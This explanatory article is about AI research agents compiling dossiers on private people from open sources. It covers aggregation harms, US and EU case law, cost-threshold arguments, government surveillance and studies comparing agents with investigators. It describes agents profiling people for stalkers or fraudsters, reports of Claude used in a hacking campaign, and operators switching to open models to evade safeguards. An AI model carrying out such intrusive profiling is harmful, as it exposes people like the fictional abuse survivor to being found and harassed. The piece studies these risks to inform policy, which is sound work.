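# AI research agents and open-source intelligence: profiling people, reconnaissance and how misuse can be limited

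## What open-source intelligence is and how AI agents carry it out

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is information gathered from publicly available sources and analysed to answer a question. Typical sources are social media posts, company and court records, news archives, maps, satellite images and flight data. Intelligence services developed the practice over the twentieth century, and police forces, companies, journalists, human rights investigators, hobbyists and criminals now use it too. Research agents, which are language models with search and browsing tools, do a growing share of the work. An agent chooses its own next steps until it has answered the question, and its user needs no training in investigation.

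AI agents can investigate a company, a bombing or a ship's movements, but problems arise when they investigate a person. A dossier, which is a profile of one person drawn from many sources, can consist entirely of facts that were never secret. Even before the web, people asked whether compiling such facts does harm that the scattered facts did not. Judges have answered partly by pointing to how much work the compiling took, and agents make that work much easier.

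### Who uses it, and under what name

In March 2024 the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, published a joint strategy. They defined OSINT, according to the CIA's *IC OSINT Strategy Rollout* (2024), as intelligence derived exclusively from "publicly or commercially available information" that meets a specific intelligence need. The word "commercially" matters, because it brings in data that a buyer has to pay for. The strategy's name for OSINT, which appears in *A Roundtable Debate About OSINT*, is "the INT of first resort". (INT is the trade's suffix for a way of collecting intelligence, as in SIGINT for intercepted signals.)

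The practice is much older than the acronym OSINT. *The AI Spy*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts how British and American monitoring services listened to foreign radio broadcasts and speeches during the Second World War to follow what the enemy was doing. The web later let people outside government do the same kind of work. Companies use OSINT for market intelligence. Bellingcat, an investigative collective, publishes open-source investigations, and a volunteer community known as Sedition Hunters helped the FBI identify people who took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Running a dating match's photograph through an image search is also OSINT, on a small scale.

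Human rights investigators have a particular need for open-source intelligence because they often start work long after the events, cannot enter the country, and have no police powers there. The United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley therefore wrote a professional standard, the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020). One of its examples is a UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar that drew partly on open sources. The Gambia later relied on the mission's reports when it brought a genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice. Di Salvo (2026) notes in *Turning OSINV inside the machine* that journalists and civil society groups increasingly speak of "open-source investigations" to avoid the military overtones of "intelligence".

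People with less welcome aims want much the same profiles. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents profile people, lists reasons why a stranger might compile a dossier: to harass someone, write a convincing fraudulent message, screen job candidates in bulk, or enrich the customer profiles of a shop or social media platform. The same profile would probably serve either a recruiter or a fraudster.

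### Open, bought, leaked and stolen data

OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley define open source information as anything that a member of the public can observe, purchase or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. Observing includes reading a site that requires registration, provided that anyone may register and the reader bypasses no privacy or security controls. Requesting means filing a freedom-of-information request with a public body. Asking a private person questions falls outside the definition, even online.

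Data that is for sale does not always fit the ordinary sense of "open". Under the Berkeley definition, a paid database counts as open if anyone can subscribe, but not if the seller deals only with police or licensed private investigators. ODNI's *IC Data Management Lexicon* uses a separate term, "commercially available information", and warns that such information is not necessarily available to the general public. The data comes from phones, cars and household appliances. Its buyers include businesses, charities and foreign adversaries, according to ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024).

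An expert panel told ODNI in January 2022 that such data can expose a person's private behaviour and social connections, and that people can misuse it to "ruin reputations, and cause emotional distress", as CBS News reported when the government released the panel's document. The panel also concluded that public availability is "no longer a good proxy for non-sensitive information", in a passage that IAPP's *A view from DC* reproduces. ODNI responded with extra rules for what it calls sensitive commercial data. These cover bought datasets that contain a substantial volume of identifying information about Americans, or more than a trivial amount of material on such things as health, religion or a person's "pattern of life", meaning their routine as observed over time. The rules exclude newspapers, published works and public records. Buying a file that shows someone's weekly routine therefore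 triggers the extra rules, but having an agent piece together the same routine from free web pages apparently does not, although the agencies' general privacy rules still apply.

Leaked data is material that someone with access released without permission or that a careless holder left exposed. Stolen data is material that an intruder took. Both often end up on public websites. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center treat such material as technically open source once it is public, but warn that law and ethics may still restrict its use. This definition is awkward because stolen data becomes open source as soon as the thief posts it. It makes more sense to classify data by how it left its holder than by where a searcher found it. A research agent that reads whatever a search returns will mix leaked and stolen data with other kinds in one dossier unless its operator makes it record where each fact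 came from.

Automated copying of web pages in bulk is another grey area. It may breach a website's terms of service, and the site may ban the person who does it, but OHCHR and the Human Rights Center point out that a breach of terms is not in itself illegal.

### How a human investigation runs

An investigation starts with a question narrow enough to answer, such as who owns a ship, where someone filmed a video, or whether an applicant holds the degree she lists. The next step is collection. The investigator searches, reads, and saves relevant material, noting where and when she found it because web pages change and disappear.

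She then has to decide which records and accounts belong to the same person, a step called entity resolution. Many dossiers go wrong here because people share names, change their names when they marry, and move house, and a photograph may show a cousin. A missed match leaves a gap in the file, but a false match adds a stranger's bankruptcy or conviction to it, and every later inference builds on that error.

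The investigator then verifies the remaining material. She looks for the original source of each claim, checks whether a second source is independent or has only copied the first, and checks whether pictures match their captions. Finally, she reports what she found, how sure she is, and what she could not establish.

OHCHR and the Human Rights Center divide the work more finely, into online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis. They draw these stages as a circle because each finding opens new lines of inquiry. They also advise investigators to collect an item only for a purpose they can state, only if they need it, and only in proportion to that purpose, and generally to select items by hand rather than copy in bulk. A person working by hand has some reason to follow this advice anyway, since every extra page takes time. Collecting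 another page takes an agent almost no effort, so whoever designed it or set it to work has to limit what it collects.

### The agent loop

A research agent repeats a short cycle. The model writes down the information needed to answer the question. It runs a search or opens a page, reads the result, notes the useful parts and compares them with the question. It then uses those notes to choose the next query. The cycle ends when the model judges that it has an answer or reaches a limit its operator set. Engineers call this pattern ReAct, short for "reason and act".

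OSINT software existed long before AI agents. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies, describes the older tools as each built for a single job, such as copying web pages, sorting them by keyword or picking out names. A person had to move the results from each program to the next and decide what they meant. An AI agent moves the results itself and does much of the interpretation.

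When asked about a person, a chatbot without a search tool draws only on its training text. That text contains a good deal about celebrities, very little about most private people and nothing about events after training ended, and the chatbot may invent details to fill the gaps. A chatbot with a search tool can fetch current pages. In its simple form, it searches once or a few times, summarises the results and stops. The user still has to work out what to ask next, which is a large part of an investigator's skill.

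An agent that works for hours also decides what to look up next. Its tenth query can use a name that first appeared in the results of the ninth, and it can return to an early source after a later one contradicts it. But a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so over several hours it relies on its own notes, and mistakes in them tends to persist. If the agent confuses two people with the same name in the first half hour, it may spend the rest of the run adding to a profile that combines them.

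Chen and colleagues sort personal information by the kind of system needed to find it. An ordinary keyword search turns up explicit facts such as an email address. A language model can also infer facts that are not stated in a text. In one of their examples, a model estimates a blogger's city and age from mentions of a kind of traffic turn, a price and a television programme. An agent can combine material from several unrelated sites to assemble patterns that no single source contains.

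An AI agent can use personal information that its model memorised in training, or it can gather the information with tools. Most earlier privacy research dealt with memorised data, and one defence was to make the model forget it. That defence doesn't work against an agent that can read the source page again.

It is hard to establish how reliable the results are. A review by Palmieri and colleagues found a great deal of research on collection and analysis but little on verification. More than twenty of the studies it covers raise hallucination (a model's presenting false statements as fact) as a concern, but only one measured it from start to finish in an OSINT system. That study found a rate of 4%, under favourable conditions that other researchers cannot reproduce. None of the agent systems was tested against deliberately planted false material, although people do plant it. The 4% figure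 is too little evidence to conclude either that agents can work unsupervised or that their dossiers are full of errors. Sarah Cammarata, a corporate intelligence analyst who uses AI tools in her work, told Communications of the ACM that anything from a language model needs double or triple checking against other sources.

### Why harmless facts can add up to harm

Ana Verhoeven, a fictional physiotherapist, moved to a new town to get away from a violent partner. Her clinic's website shows her photograph and working days. A running club publishes race results that include her surname. A parish newsletter thanks her and the other volunteers who lock up the hall on Thursday nights. Each publisher had a sensible reason to share this information, and any neighbour might know any of it. But by combining these details, her former partner could learn which town she lives in, where she works, and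 an hour of the week when she is likely to be alone in a building.

Aggregation means joining scattered facts so that together they reveal what no single source does. ODNI's *Statement on the Intelligence Community's Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) notes that data people often see as not especially sensitive by itself can, in the aggregate and with better analytic tools, raise significant concerns about privacy and civil liberties. People like Ana have been protected mostly by the tedium of finding and joining these facts. This protection is called practical obscurity, and public facts have it when finding and joining them takes too much work.

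The phrase became famous through the U.S. Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee*. Journalists had used the Freedom of Information Act to request the FBI's "rap sheets", which summarize a person's arrests, charges and convictions, on several brothers. The FBI released the files of the brothers who had died but, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, refused to release the file of the last living brother. The journalists argued that the events on his rap sheet were already public, so he had almost no privacy interest in the summary. An appeals court had largely agreed with them.

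The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, calling this a "cramped notion of personal privacy". It saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. The justices wrote that a compilation's power to affect privacy "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information contained within". The ruling was unanimous, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1989) called it a "strikingly broad victory for the Government".

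The justices treated the money the government had spent preparing and indexing the files as evidence that their contents were not otherwise "freely available". By that reasoning, the privacy interest depends partly on how hard the information is to find, and easier searching weakens it. The decision is also narrower than its reputation suggests. It concerns what federal agencies must release under one statute, and the justices separated that from the question of when a person can sue for invasion of privacy or invoke the Constitution. It does not stop a private citizen from visiting the courthouses or sending an AI agent to read whatever the courthouses have put online.

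The same opinion discusses an older case about military cadets that shows why removing names is often not enough. Law students had asked for summaries of disciplinary cases with the identifying details removed. The Court said officials must consider whether fellow cadets and staff, as well as the public, could identify a cadet from what remained, because people who already know part of the story can fill in the rest. Ana's former partner is in that position because he already knows her face, profession and hobbies.

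Europe's best-known ruling on the subject, *Google Spain SL v Agencia Espanola de Proteccion de Datos* (2014), came twenty-five years after the American one. A man had objected to what a search for his name brought up. The Court of Justice of the European Union observed that such a search gives any internet user a structured overview of a person's life, assembled from pieces that would otherwise have been very hard to connect. It held that the search engine may have to remove links from the results for a person's name even where, as SCL's *Google Spain* stresses, the original page is lawful and stays online. This limits compilation through name searches, but readers can still find the page by other routes. The case arose under data protection law, which gives Europeans a legal means, which Americans mostly lack, of challenging such compilation.

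A related idea in American constitutional law is the mosaic theory, which holds that pieces of information of little use alone become significant in combination. It began in intelligence work, and government lawyers used it to justify withholding documents that looked innocuous. Judges later applied it to police surveillance. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but watching a driver on a public road traditionally did not count as a search. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010) a federal appeals court held that tracking a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks was a search, because no passer-by would see all of a person's movements over a month. The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012) on the narrower ground that officers had physically attached a device to the car, though five justices, in separate opinions, showed sympathy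 for the broader reasoning. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a long run of location records from a phone company.

Courts have not settled when gathering individually harmless pieces of information becomes a search. In *Carpenter*, the Court held that obtaining seven days of records was a search and left open whether obtaining fewer would be. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it does not protect Ana from her former partner. Whether it covers data that the government buys is disputed. Baumohl (2023), in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies' Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, written for the privacy group EPIC, contrasted the agencies' purchases of location data with the ruling in *Carpenter*. ODNI's 2024 policy framework requires the head of the agency or a delegate to approve sensitive purchases,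 whereas a warrant would come from a judge.

In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy means that information flows in ways that suit the setting it came from, so it does not depend on counting facts or days. Chen and colleagues, who build their study on the theory, describe a flow by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information, and transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information is passed on. In the parish newsletter, the sender is the parish, the recipients are parishioners, the subject is Ana, the information is her Thursday duty, and the principle is something like "so that we can thank her". When an agent copies the line into a dossier for her former partner, the subject and the information stay the same, but the recipient and the principle change. That change violates her privacy, and it hardly matters whether the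 newsletter was "public".

People seem to find aggregation invasive even when the information is already public. Chen and colleagues studied a social media post about AI search tools that had compiled information on students. The post drew more than 13,000 likes and 2,159 comments. Commenters described feeling violated and helpless, although the names and schools were often already public. One heavily shared post is weak evidence about the public at large, because the people who comment on such a post are the ones it upset.

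Contextual integrity creates a difficulty for journalism, because a reporter who uses an official's holiday photographs to show unexplained wealth also moves information out of the setting it was meant for. Nissenbaum argues that breaking an established norm counts against a new flow of information, but that the flow may still be justified if it serves values that outweigh the norm. That seems right, but somebody then has to weigh purposes, and there is usually no way to determine a reader's purpose through a web page or a search tool.

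### Three senses of "force multiplier"

Both supporters and critics of AI describe it as a force multiplier for investigators, a military term for anything that lets the same force achieve more. In OSINT, this means getting more output from the same amount of money, time or skill. The three need to be considered separately because some people are short of money, while others are short of time or skill.

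AI can reduce the money, time and training that open-source intelligence requires. The saving in money is the easiest to measure. Chen and colleagues report profiles for under $3 each, which matters most to someone who wants thousands of them. Professionals gain time. Cammarata says that collection in a corporate investigation can take days or weeks, and that AI frees analysts to question the data. AI also reduces the training a person needs to do the work at all. Machine translation already lets analysts investigate in languages they cannot read, and Palmieri and colleagues describe agents that run several specialist tools in one workflow, each of which would once have needed its own expert.

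A security ministry with a thousand trained analysts gains little from an agent that reduces the skill required, but an agent that saves time lets it watch more people. A vengeful former partner with plenty of free time but no idea where to begin mainly needs the skill. Evidence about one kind of saving is therefore poor evidence about another. For example, an experiment in which experts finish sooner doesn't show whether a beginner could finish at all. The output must also be correct. If an agent produces ten dossiers in the time a person needs for one, but three are about the wrong person, it has caused trouble for three strangers and increased useful output at most sevenfold.

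## Four views of what the agents change

Nearly everyone who writes about AI agents and open-source intelligence agrees that the agents make investigation easier, but they disagree about how much that matters and for whom. Some computer scientists think most people were safe from investigation because it took so much work, and that agents are removing that protection. Sceptics think agents are speeding up an existing practice. Journalists, investigators and people who search for the missing can use the same tools, and would lose them if providers became too strict. Civil liberties groups worry mostly about governments. These views are partly compatible, and several of the people below hold more than one.

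### Cost as protection

*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cost of investigating people has always protected privacy online, because "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation". The researchers built an agent that writes dossiers and tested it on consenting volunteers. They report that it matched professional investigators on a set of intrusive questions at an eighteenth of the cost. They accept that cost never protected privacy completely. Data brokers already assembled consumer profiles, face-search services indexed photographs from across the web, and a skilled investigator could identify someone from scattered clues. But those efforts typically needed specialised data and tools, or a lot of human work.

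Chen and colleagues make the same case, writing that a stranger who starts with little more than a name and an employer can now get an accurate and detailed profile "for the price of a cup of coffee". Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), who studied pseudonymous accounts in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, say that the models use signals a skilled investigator would recognise, and that what has changed is the cost of using them. The argument therefore holds even if an agent is somewhat worse than a detective, as long as it is far cheaper.

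The reasoning amounts to a threshold. Let G be what a successful dossier on a certain person is worth to the investigator, p the chance of success, and C the cost, counting time and the risk of getting caught as well as money. The investigation is worth doing only when

p × G > C

Volunteers in the study by Paleka and colleagues guessed that a human would need about 30 hours to produce a dossier like theirs. At the rates the study's investigators charged, that comes to about $2,200, against about $100 for the agent, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. If the chance of success is one half, a dossier has to be worth more than $4,400 to make hiring the human worthwhile, but only more than $200 for the agent. The 30 hours is a guess by people who don't investigate for a living, so the $4,400 threshold is more an illustration than a reliable estimate.

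Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, worked out an earlier form of the argument in 2010, in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. He wanted to explain why so few internet users come to harm when so many neglect basic precautions. Some attacks, such as a fraudulent email sent to millions, take almost the same effort however many people they reach, while others take effort for each victim. An attacker who works victim by victim reaches far fewer people, so she has to pick ones worth much more than average. She can only do this if value is concentrated in a few people and visible from outside. Wealth and fame are concentrated in this way, so a rational attacker of this kind ignores nearly everybody.

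The number of people who lose this protection when C falls depends on how G is distributed across the population. Suppose the number of people whose dossier is worth more than G is proportional to G to the power −a. Cutting C by a factor of k, with p unchanged, then multiplies the number of people worth investigating by k to the power a. For the 22-fold fall in the example above, the number grows about five times if a is 0.5, 22 times if a is 1, and about a hundred times if a is 1.5. The value of a for dossiers is unknown and probably differs between fraudsters, employers and police forces.

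An agent can also weaken Herley's condition that value must be visible, since it can look for signs of money or influence. In a later paper, *Security, Cybercrime and Scale*, Herley wrote that attackers who prey on internet users need either costs that scale or an efficient way to find worthwhile targets in a large population. Agents might provide the second, but they still fall short on the first because every extra dossier costs money. A million profiles at just under $3 each would cost nearly $3 million, and a million of the longer $100 dossiers would cost $100 million. Those sums are affordable for governments and large companies but not for a lone fraudster.

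Herley's attackers want profit, whereas Ana Verhoeven's former partner wants to find her and would give up every evening for a year to do it. The inequality already held for him before agents existed, and an agent improves his chance of success. A lower threshold newly exposes people who attract only mild interest and whom nobody would have spent a week investigating, such as an applicant for a flat, a neighbour in a planning dispute or someone who annoyed a stranger online.

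### An old trade, done faster

Before agents, a person who wanted to know about a stranger could pay a people-search site a few dollars for old addresses and relatives' names, hire a detective, or spend an evening looking. One commenter on *Intelligence dissolves privacy*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, recalls a university game in which students had to "kill" an assigned fellow student with a toy weapon. The commenter used public pages to work out where the target would be and caught her an hour after the game began. Another player was even faster. The commenter concludes that AI will make privacy easy to remove at scale, because finding the target took only effort. The story also shows that the target had little privacy even without AI.

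Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, holds a version of this view about governments. He told Axios, in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but doesn't fundamentally change whom governments target. He doesn't think this makes it harmless, and he stresses that authoritarian states are already using AI for repression. His observation also fits the threshold argument, because a security service that has always watched religious minorities or dissidents can keep the same categories and investigate many more people in each. Axios gives the example of a single Chinese religious affairs office that now uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month.

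The agents also depend on the older trade in personal data. The agent that Paleka and colleagues built could query commercial databases, including services that search past leaks, according to Antipov (2026) in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab. Some of the agent's apparent skill is therefore the earlier work of data sellers. The agent might do noticeably worse without access to their files, and a person with access might do noticeably better than the unaided searcher used for comparison.

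Other sceptics doubt what AI companies report about their own products. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to carry out most of a hacking campaign with little human involvement. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get the models to do things that nobody else could. A provider has some interest in describing its models as powerful, and outsiders usually can't inspect the logs. But models have improved greatly since then, so Tentler's doubt is a poor guide to what attackers can do with models in late 2026.

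Antipov reports that nearly all of the volunteers who reviewed their dossiers found at least one mistake. In one case, the agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for the profile of a volunteer's sister. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their evidence. Many of their test accounts belonged to people who had openly linked the accounts to their real names before the researchers removed the links, and such people are probably easier to identify than someone who is trying to hide.

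These points weaken the claim that agents can do something no investigator could. They do much less to weaken the threshold argument, which needs only a large enough change of degree. To answer it, a sceptic has to show that the saving is small compared with what people could already do, or that the remaining costs are still too high for most investigations to be worthwhile. Herley's work gives the second reply some support by showing that many technically possible attacks make no economic sense, because an attacker still has to turn access into money.

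### Who would lose the tool

Dossiers have ordinary uses. Reporters compile them on ministers, banks on new clients, charities on donors, and tenants on landlords. A human rights investigator identifying a commander in a video must link a face, a name and a unit, and a police state takes much the same steps to identify a demonstrator. People who compile dossiers for ordinary purposes argue that restrictions on AI research agents will affect them first because they use mainstream products under their own names and obey the terms of service.

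Missing persons are the favourite example. In *A Framework for Embedding Generative and Agentic AI in Open Source Intelligence*, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues designed a research agent that passes important findings to a person for review. They tested it on missing-person searches because these are complex and urgent, and they report better coverage, accuracy and speed than with conventional methods. This was a proof of concept, so it is early evidence at best.

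The example also carries a risk, because some missing adults have left on purpose. Ana's former partner could truthfully describe himself as a man looking for a woman who disappeared, and a search tool could not distinguish him from a frightened brother. Police forces and tracing charities deal with this by finding the person first and asking whether she wants anyone to know. A human reviewer can apply that rule if her organisation has it. Because the safeguard comes from the organisation, a copy of the software in private hands lacks it.

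Much of the work in journalism is duller. La Silla Vacía, an independent news site in Colombia, spent a year building a chatbot to search its own archive, as its staff describe in *What We Learned Building a Chatbot for La Silla Vacía's Newsroom Archive*, published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network. Everything in the archive had already been published, but a news archive is full of facts about named people, and a rule against combining such facts would apply to it unless the rule had an exception for the press. Whoever wrote that exception would have to decide who counts as the press, which is hard when volunteers such as Sedition Hunters do some of the best work.

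Institutions have begun to use agents for routine profiles too. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes one that compiles dossiers on scholars, covering their publications, grants and the wider effects of their research. It alternates between planning and searching for up to 25 turns, using five research databases and the web, and a separate step then looks for gaps, duplicates, contradictions and weak sources. The evaluators tested the discovery of profile pages separately because a wrong match there makes the rest of the dossier unreliable. They used two groups of five scholars and compared the agent with a person searching alone and with a person using a chat assistant. A reviewer can confirm a scholar's page at a glance, but few private people have an official page to check against.

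Shops and recruiters have a reason to profile even people in whom they have no particular interest, because profiles can improve the suggestions they make. Chen and colleagues profiled thirty volunteers and used the profiles to generate job suggestions, product suggestions and headlines. In blind comparisons with suggestions made using less information, the volunteers preferred the ones based on their profiles 70% to 97% of the time, depending on the task and the rival method. Each profile cost less than $3, so a shop can cover the cost if it expects about $3 of extra profit from the customer. The customer benefits only if she likes accurate suggestions more than she dislikes how the shop got them.

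Chen and colleagues also describe running an agent on oneself, a use with no obvious victim. Three quarters of their volunteers discovered information that someone had published without their consent, and four fifths approved of the audit. All of them said the information was out of their control. The researchers then helped some of them file erasure requests with the publishers, citing the sources the agent had found, and got the original pages and their copies taken down. This helps only where a law or a cooperative publisher allows removal, and the software doesn't stop a user from entering someone else's name.

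Refusals by AI models can get in the way of such work. When Chen and colleagues tried commercial products on people who had all agreed to take part, the research agent based on Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro model refused every time. It had no reliable way to verify their consent. Most of the other products refused nothing, so in that study the near absence of refusals is a bigger problem in 2026 than overly strict ones. The objection to refusals would become stronger if every provider adopted the strict policy.

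*Intelligence dissolves privacy* goes further and questions whether restricting knowledge can work for long. In its account, societies can accept what they learn about people, punish or exclude them for it, or agree to act as though they didn't know. The essay is most critical of the last option, though it concedes that laws against racial discrimination depend on it. Its example of acceptance is gay people in America, whose position improved partly because others found out how many of them there were. It recommends laws that match how people behave and close supervision of the officials who conduct surveillance. One commenter objected that a totalitarian government can easily pick off isolated dissenters, and that dissenters have usually needed some secrecy until they were numerous enough to be safe. This objection seems to deserve more weight than the essay gives it, because acceptance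 in America came after decades in which gay people could choose whom to tell.

### Governments and the limits of refusal

Civil liberties groups point out that governments already hold or can buy the data, have the budget to analyse all of it, and can arrest people, but for a long time lacked the staff to do the analysis. "The limitation used to be on collection, and is now on analysis capabilities", an interviewee said in the Hill article *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). *Intelligence dissolves privacy* applies the threshold argument to police: if a model can review phone records for a small fraction of the former cost, it may make sense to review a hundred times as many.

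A contract dispute made this a public issue in early 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US Defense Department would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and the department refused. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February that powerful AI can turn the records the government buys without a warrant into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". He thinks such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up. OpenAI's agreement with the department did not explicitly rule out this use either, according to Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026).

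The government responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology (ACLU and CDT, 2026) argued that AI tools applied to the military's immense datasets can invade privacy, chill speech and make discriminatory profiling easier, and that existing law does not protect people in the United States from this. The appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), so a company's contract terms are evidently weak protection when the customer is the government.

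In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, written for EPIC, Scott (2026) asked Congress to close two loopholes before renewing Section 702, the law under which agencies collect foreigners' communications. One lets agencies buy data from brokers, and the other allows the "incidental" collection of Americans' messages along with those of foreigners. Senator Ron Wyden, quoted in Gizmodo, called AI profiles of Americans built from purchased data "a chilling expansion of mass surveillance" that should be forbidden whatever current law allows.

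Officials also have a case for buying commercial data. It can provide valuable intelligence about foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals, according to The Spokesman-Review, and the government has argued in the past that buying it is legal. Adversaries can buy the same data. In May 2026 American lawmakers wrote to the Pentagon about reports that someone had used commercially available data to target its forces, according to a special report by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ). An agency barred from examining the data on sale would have trouble judging how exposed its own people are. That is a good reason for some purchases, but hardly for compiling profiles of the general public.

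Public accounts give some idea of current use. Gizmodo, citing the news site 404 Media, notes that the Department of Homeland Security buys location data from mobile phone advertisements. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* recounts that early in 2025 American officials reportedly used AI to review foreign students' social media accounts in order to revoke some of their visas. That monitoring needed only open sources, with no purchased or secret data. Privacy International also believes that British intelligence agencies use AI to gauge sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets, with exemptions from many of the rules that bind other users. The British government has also given a national security investment fund a further £330 million over four years for technology with both civilian and security uses, which may include AI.

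Privacy International pieced its account together from leaked documents, procurement notices and guarded official statements, and it often uses "appears" and "likely". It has solid evidence that agencies use AI, since their former heads have boasted of it in public, but thin evidence about which people they profile and how often. As a historical reason for concern, Just Security cites an American Army intelligence programme that monitored and infiltrated civil rights organisations, anti-war demonstrations and women's groups inside the United States during the Vietnam war. The Army relied on paper files and people in the crowd, and had to choose which groups were worth the manpower.

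The groups therefore conclude that legal limits matter more than what a model will or won't do. The evidence supports them on the weakness of refusals. Klein told Axios that some operators moved to open-source models, which anyone can download and run, after Anthropic's safeguards hindered them, and the government of Mali eventually ran its surveillance platform locally on other companies' models. But the Mali example also suggests a weakness in relying on law. Warrant requirements restrain governments that obey their courts, and most of the state surveillance in Anthropic's report came from governments that face little such restraint. Laws in Washington or London could limit the largest buyers of data and stop brokers from selling to foreign agencies, but they would not restrain a ministry that owns its country's phone records.

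### Where the views part

How much agents save depends on what one compares them with. Paleka and colleagues compared theirs with professional investigators, which is realistic for a law firm or a suspicious spouse with money. A teenager with a grudge would never have hired an investigator. He would have used a people-search site or spent an evening doing the search himself. The saving also depends on how thorough the human is. The human experts in Chen and colleagues' comparison spent about 18 minutes on each person, which would cost about $22 at the average rate of $72 an hour charged by the investigators in Paleka and colleagues' study. An agent at just under $3 is roughly seven times cheaper, and it found several times as many facts as the experts did.

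Errors make a dossier less reliable, but the harm often falls on someone other than the person who ordered it. A fraudster who sends a thousand personalised messages loses little if thirty contain a mistake. An employer who rejects an applicant because of a false entry may never find out, and all the harm falls on the applicant. 爱范儿 reports that in the study by Paleka and colleagues, the agent wrongly accused one volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, a claim the volunteer said could end a career. Mistakes are a reason to worry less about agents, as sceptics tend to argue, only when they harm the user rather than a third party. Courts may hold the companies that provide AI systems liable for some of this harm. Moody (2026) describes a temporary injunction from a Munich court against Google, whose AI search summaries had confused two publishers with disreputable companies. The court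 treated the summaries as Google's own statements, so the company could not defend itself by pointing to the pages it had linked.

Real use is hard to observe, so each side can interpret the missing evidence to fit its own view. AI providers see only their own customers and publish only the cases they detect. Intelligence agencies publish almost nothing. Experts told CPJ that data often changes hands several times after it leaves a phone, which makes it hard to confirm that anyone used it to target a particular journalist. A stalking victim may learn that she was found without learning how. A small number of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that misuse is rare and no evidence that it is common.

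Security researchers also disagree over whether reconnaissance is what limits attackers. Huq and Sancho argue in *From LinkedIn to Tailored Attack in 30 Minutes* that AI has dramatically lowered the time, money and skill needed to profile targets at scale. They work for Trend Micro, which sells protection against such attacks, so they have relevant expertise but also a commercial interest in that conclusion. If profiling makes up a fifth of the cost of attacking one person, and the rest goes on making contact, keeping up the deception and collecting the money, making the profile eighteen times cheaper lowers the total by only 19%. If profiling makes up nine tenths, the same improvement makes the whole attack almost seven times cheaper. Herley's reasoning suggests looking at the later stages too. AI may also be making those cheaper, in which case measuring reconnaissance alone would understate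 the change.

The remaining disagreement is about where controls can work. Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to treat intrusive investigation of ordinary people as serious misuse and to test for it before releasing a model, as they do for hacking. 爱范儿 reports that 42% of their volunteers thought an assistant should usually refuse to profile someone, 14% thought it should usually help, and the rest fell somewhere between. Investigators would rather have rules about what people do with a dossier, which would spare honest users but apply only after somebody has compiled one. Civil liberties groups want statutes that bind governments. The best place for a control depends on whom it has to stop. Ana's former partner probably uses whatever assistant is on his phone, so a refusal might well stop him, while a warrant requirement doesn't apply to him. A ministry that runs an open model on its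 own servers won't encounter refusals, so only a law that its own courts enforce can restrain it.

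## Agents compared with professional investigators

Whether cost still protects ordinary people from being profiled depends on what a dossier costs, how much of it is right, and how well a competent person would have done the same job. Researchers have compared agents with human investigators in at least three studies since 2025, and the agents were far cheaper in all of them. The difference ranged from about sevenfold to fiftyfold, mostly because the researchers set different tasks and allowed different amounts of human effort. It is much harder to estimate from these savings how many people are harmed.

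### Eighty-eight questions about seven people

Paleka and colleagues gave the same 88 questions to three professional investigators and to their agent. The questions were about seven consenting volunteers and covered family ties, relationships, where each person lived and other personal matters. The agent had no access to closed government or company systems. Antipov reports that the investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services.

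The investigators spent about four hours per person and answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16. With an average budget of $70, it answered 78% correctly, and it answered 15 questions that none of the three investigators got right.

There were 12 or 13 questions about each volunteer, so an investigator found about seven right answers per person, at roughly $41 each. The agent found as many for a little over $2 each. Raising the agent's budget from $16 to $70 added about three right answers per person, at nearly $19 each. That is still less than half the investigators' average cost, but the 18-fold saving applies only at one level of thoroughness. The investigators were scored at a single stopping point, so the test can't show how much they would have gained from another four hours.

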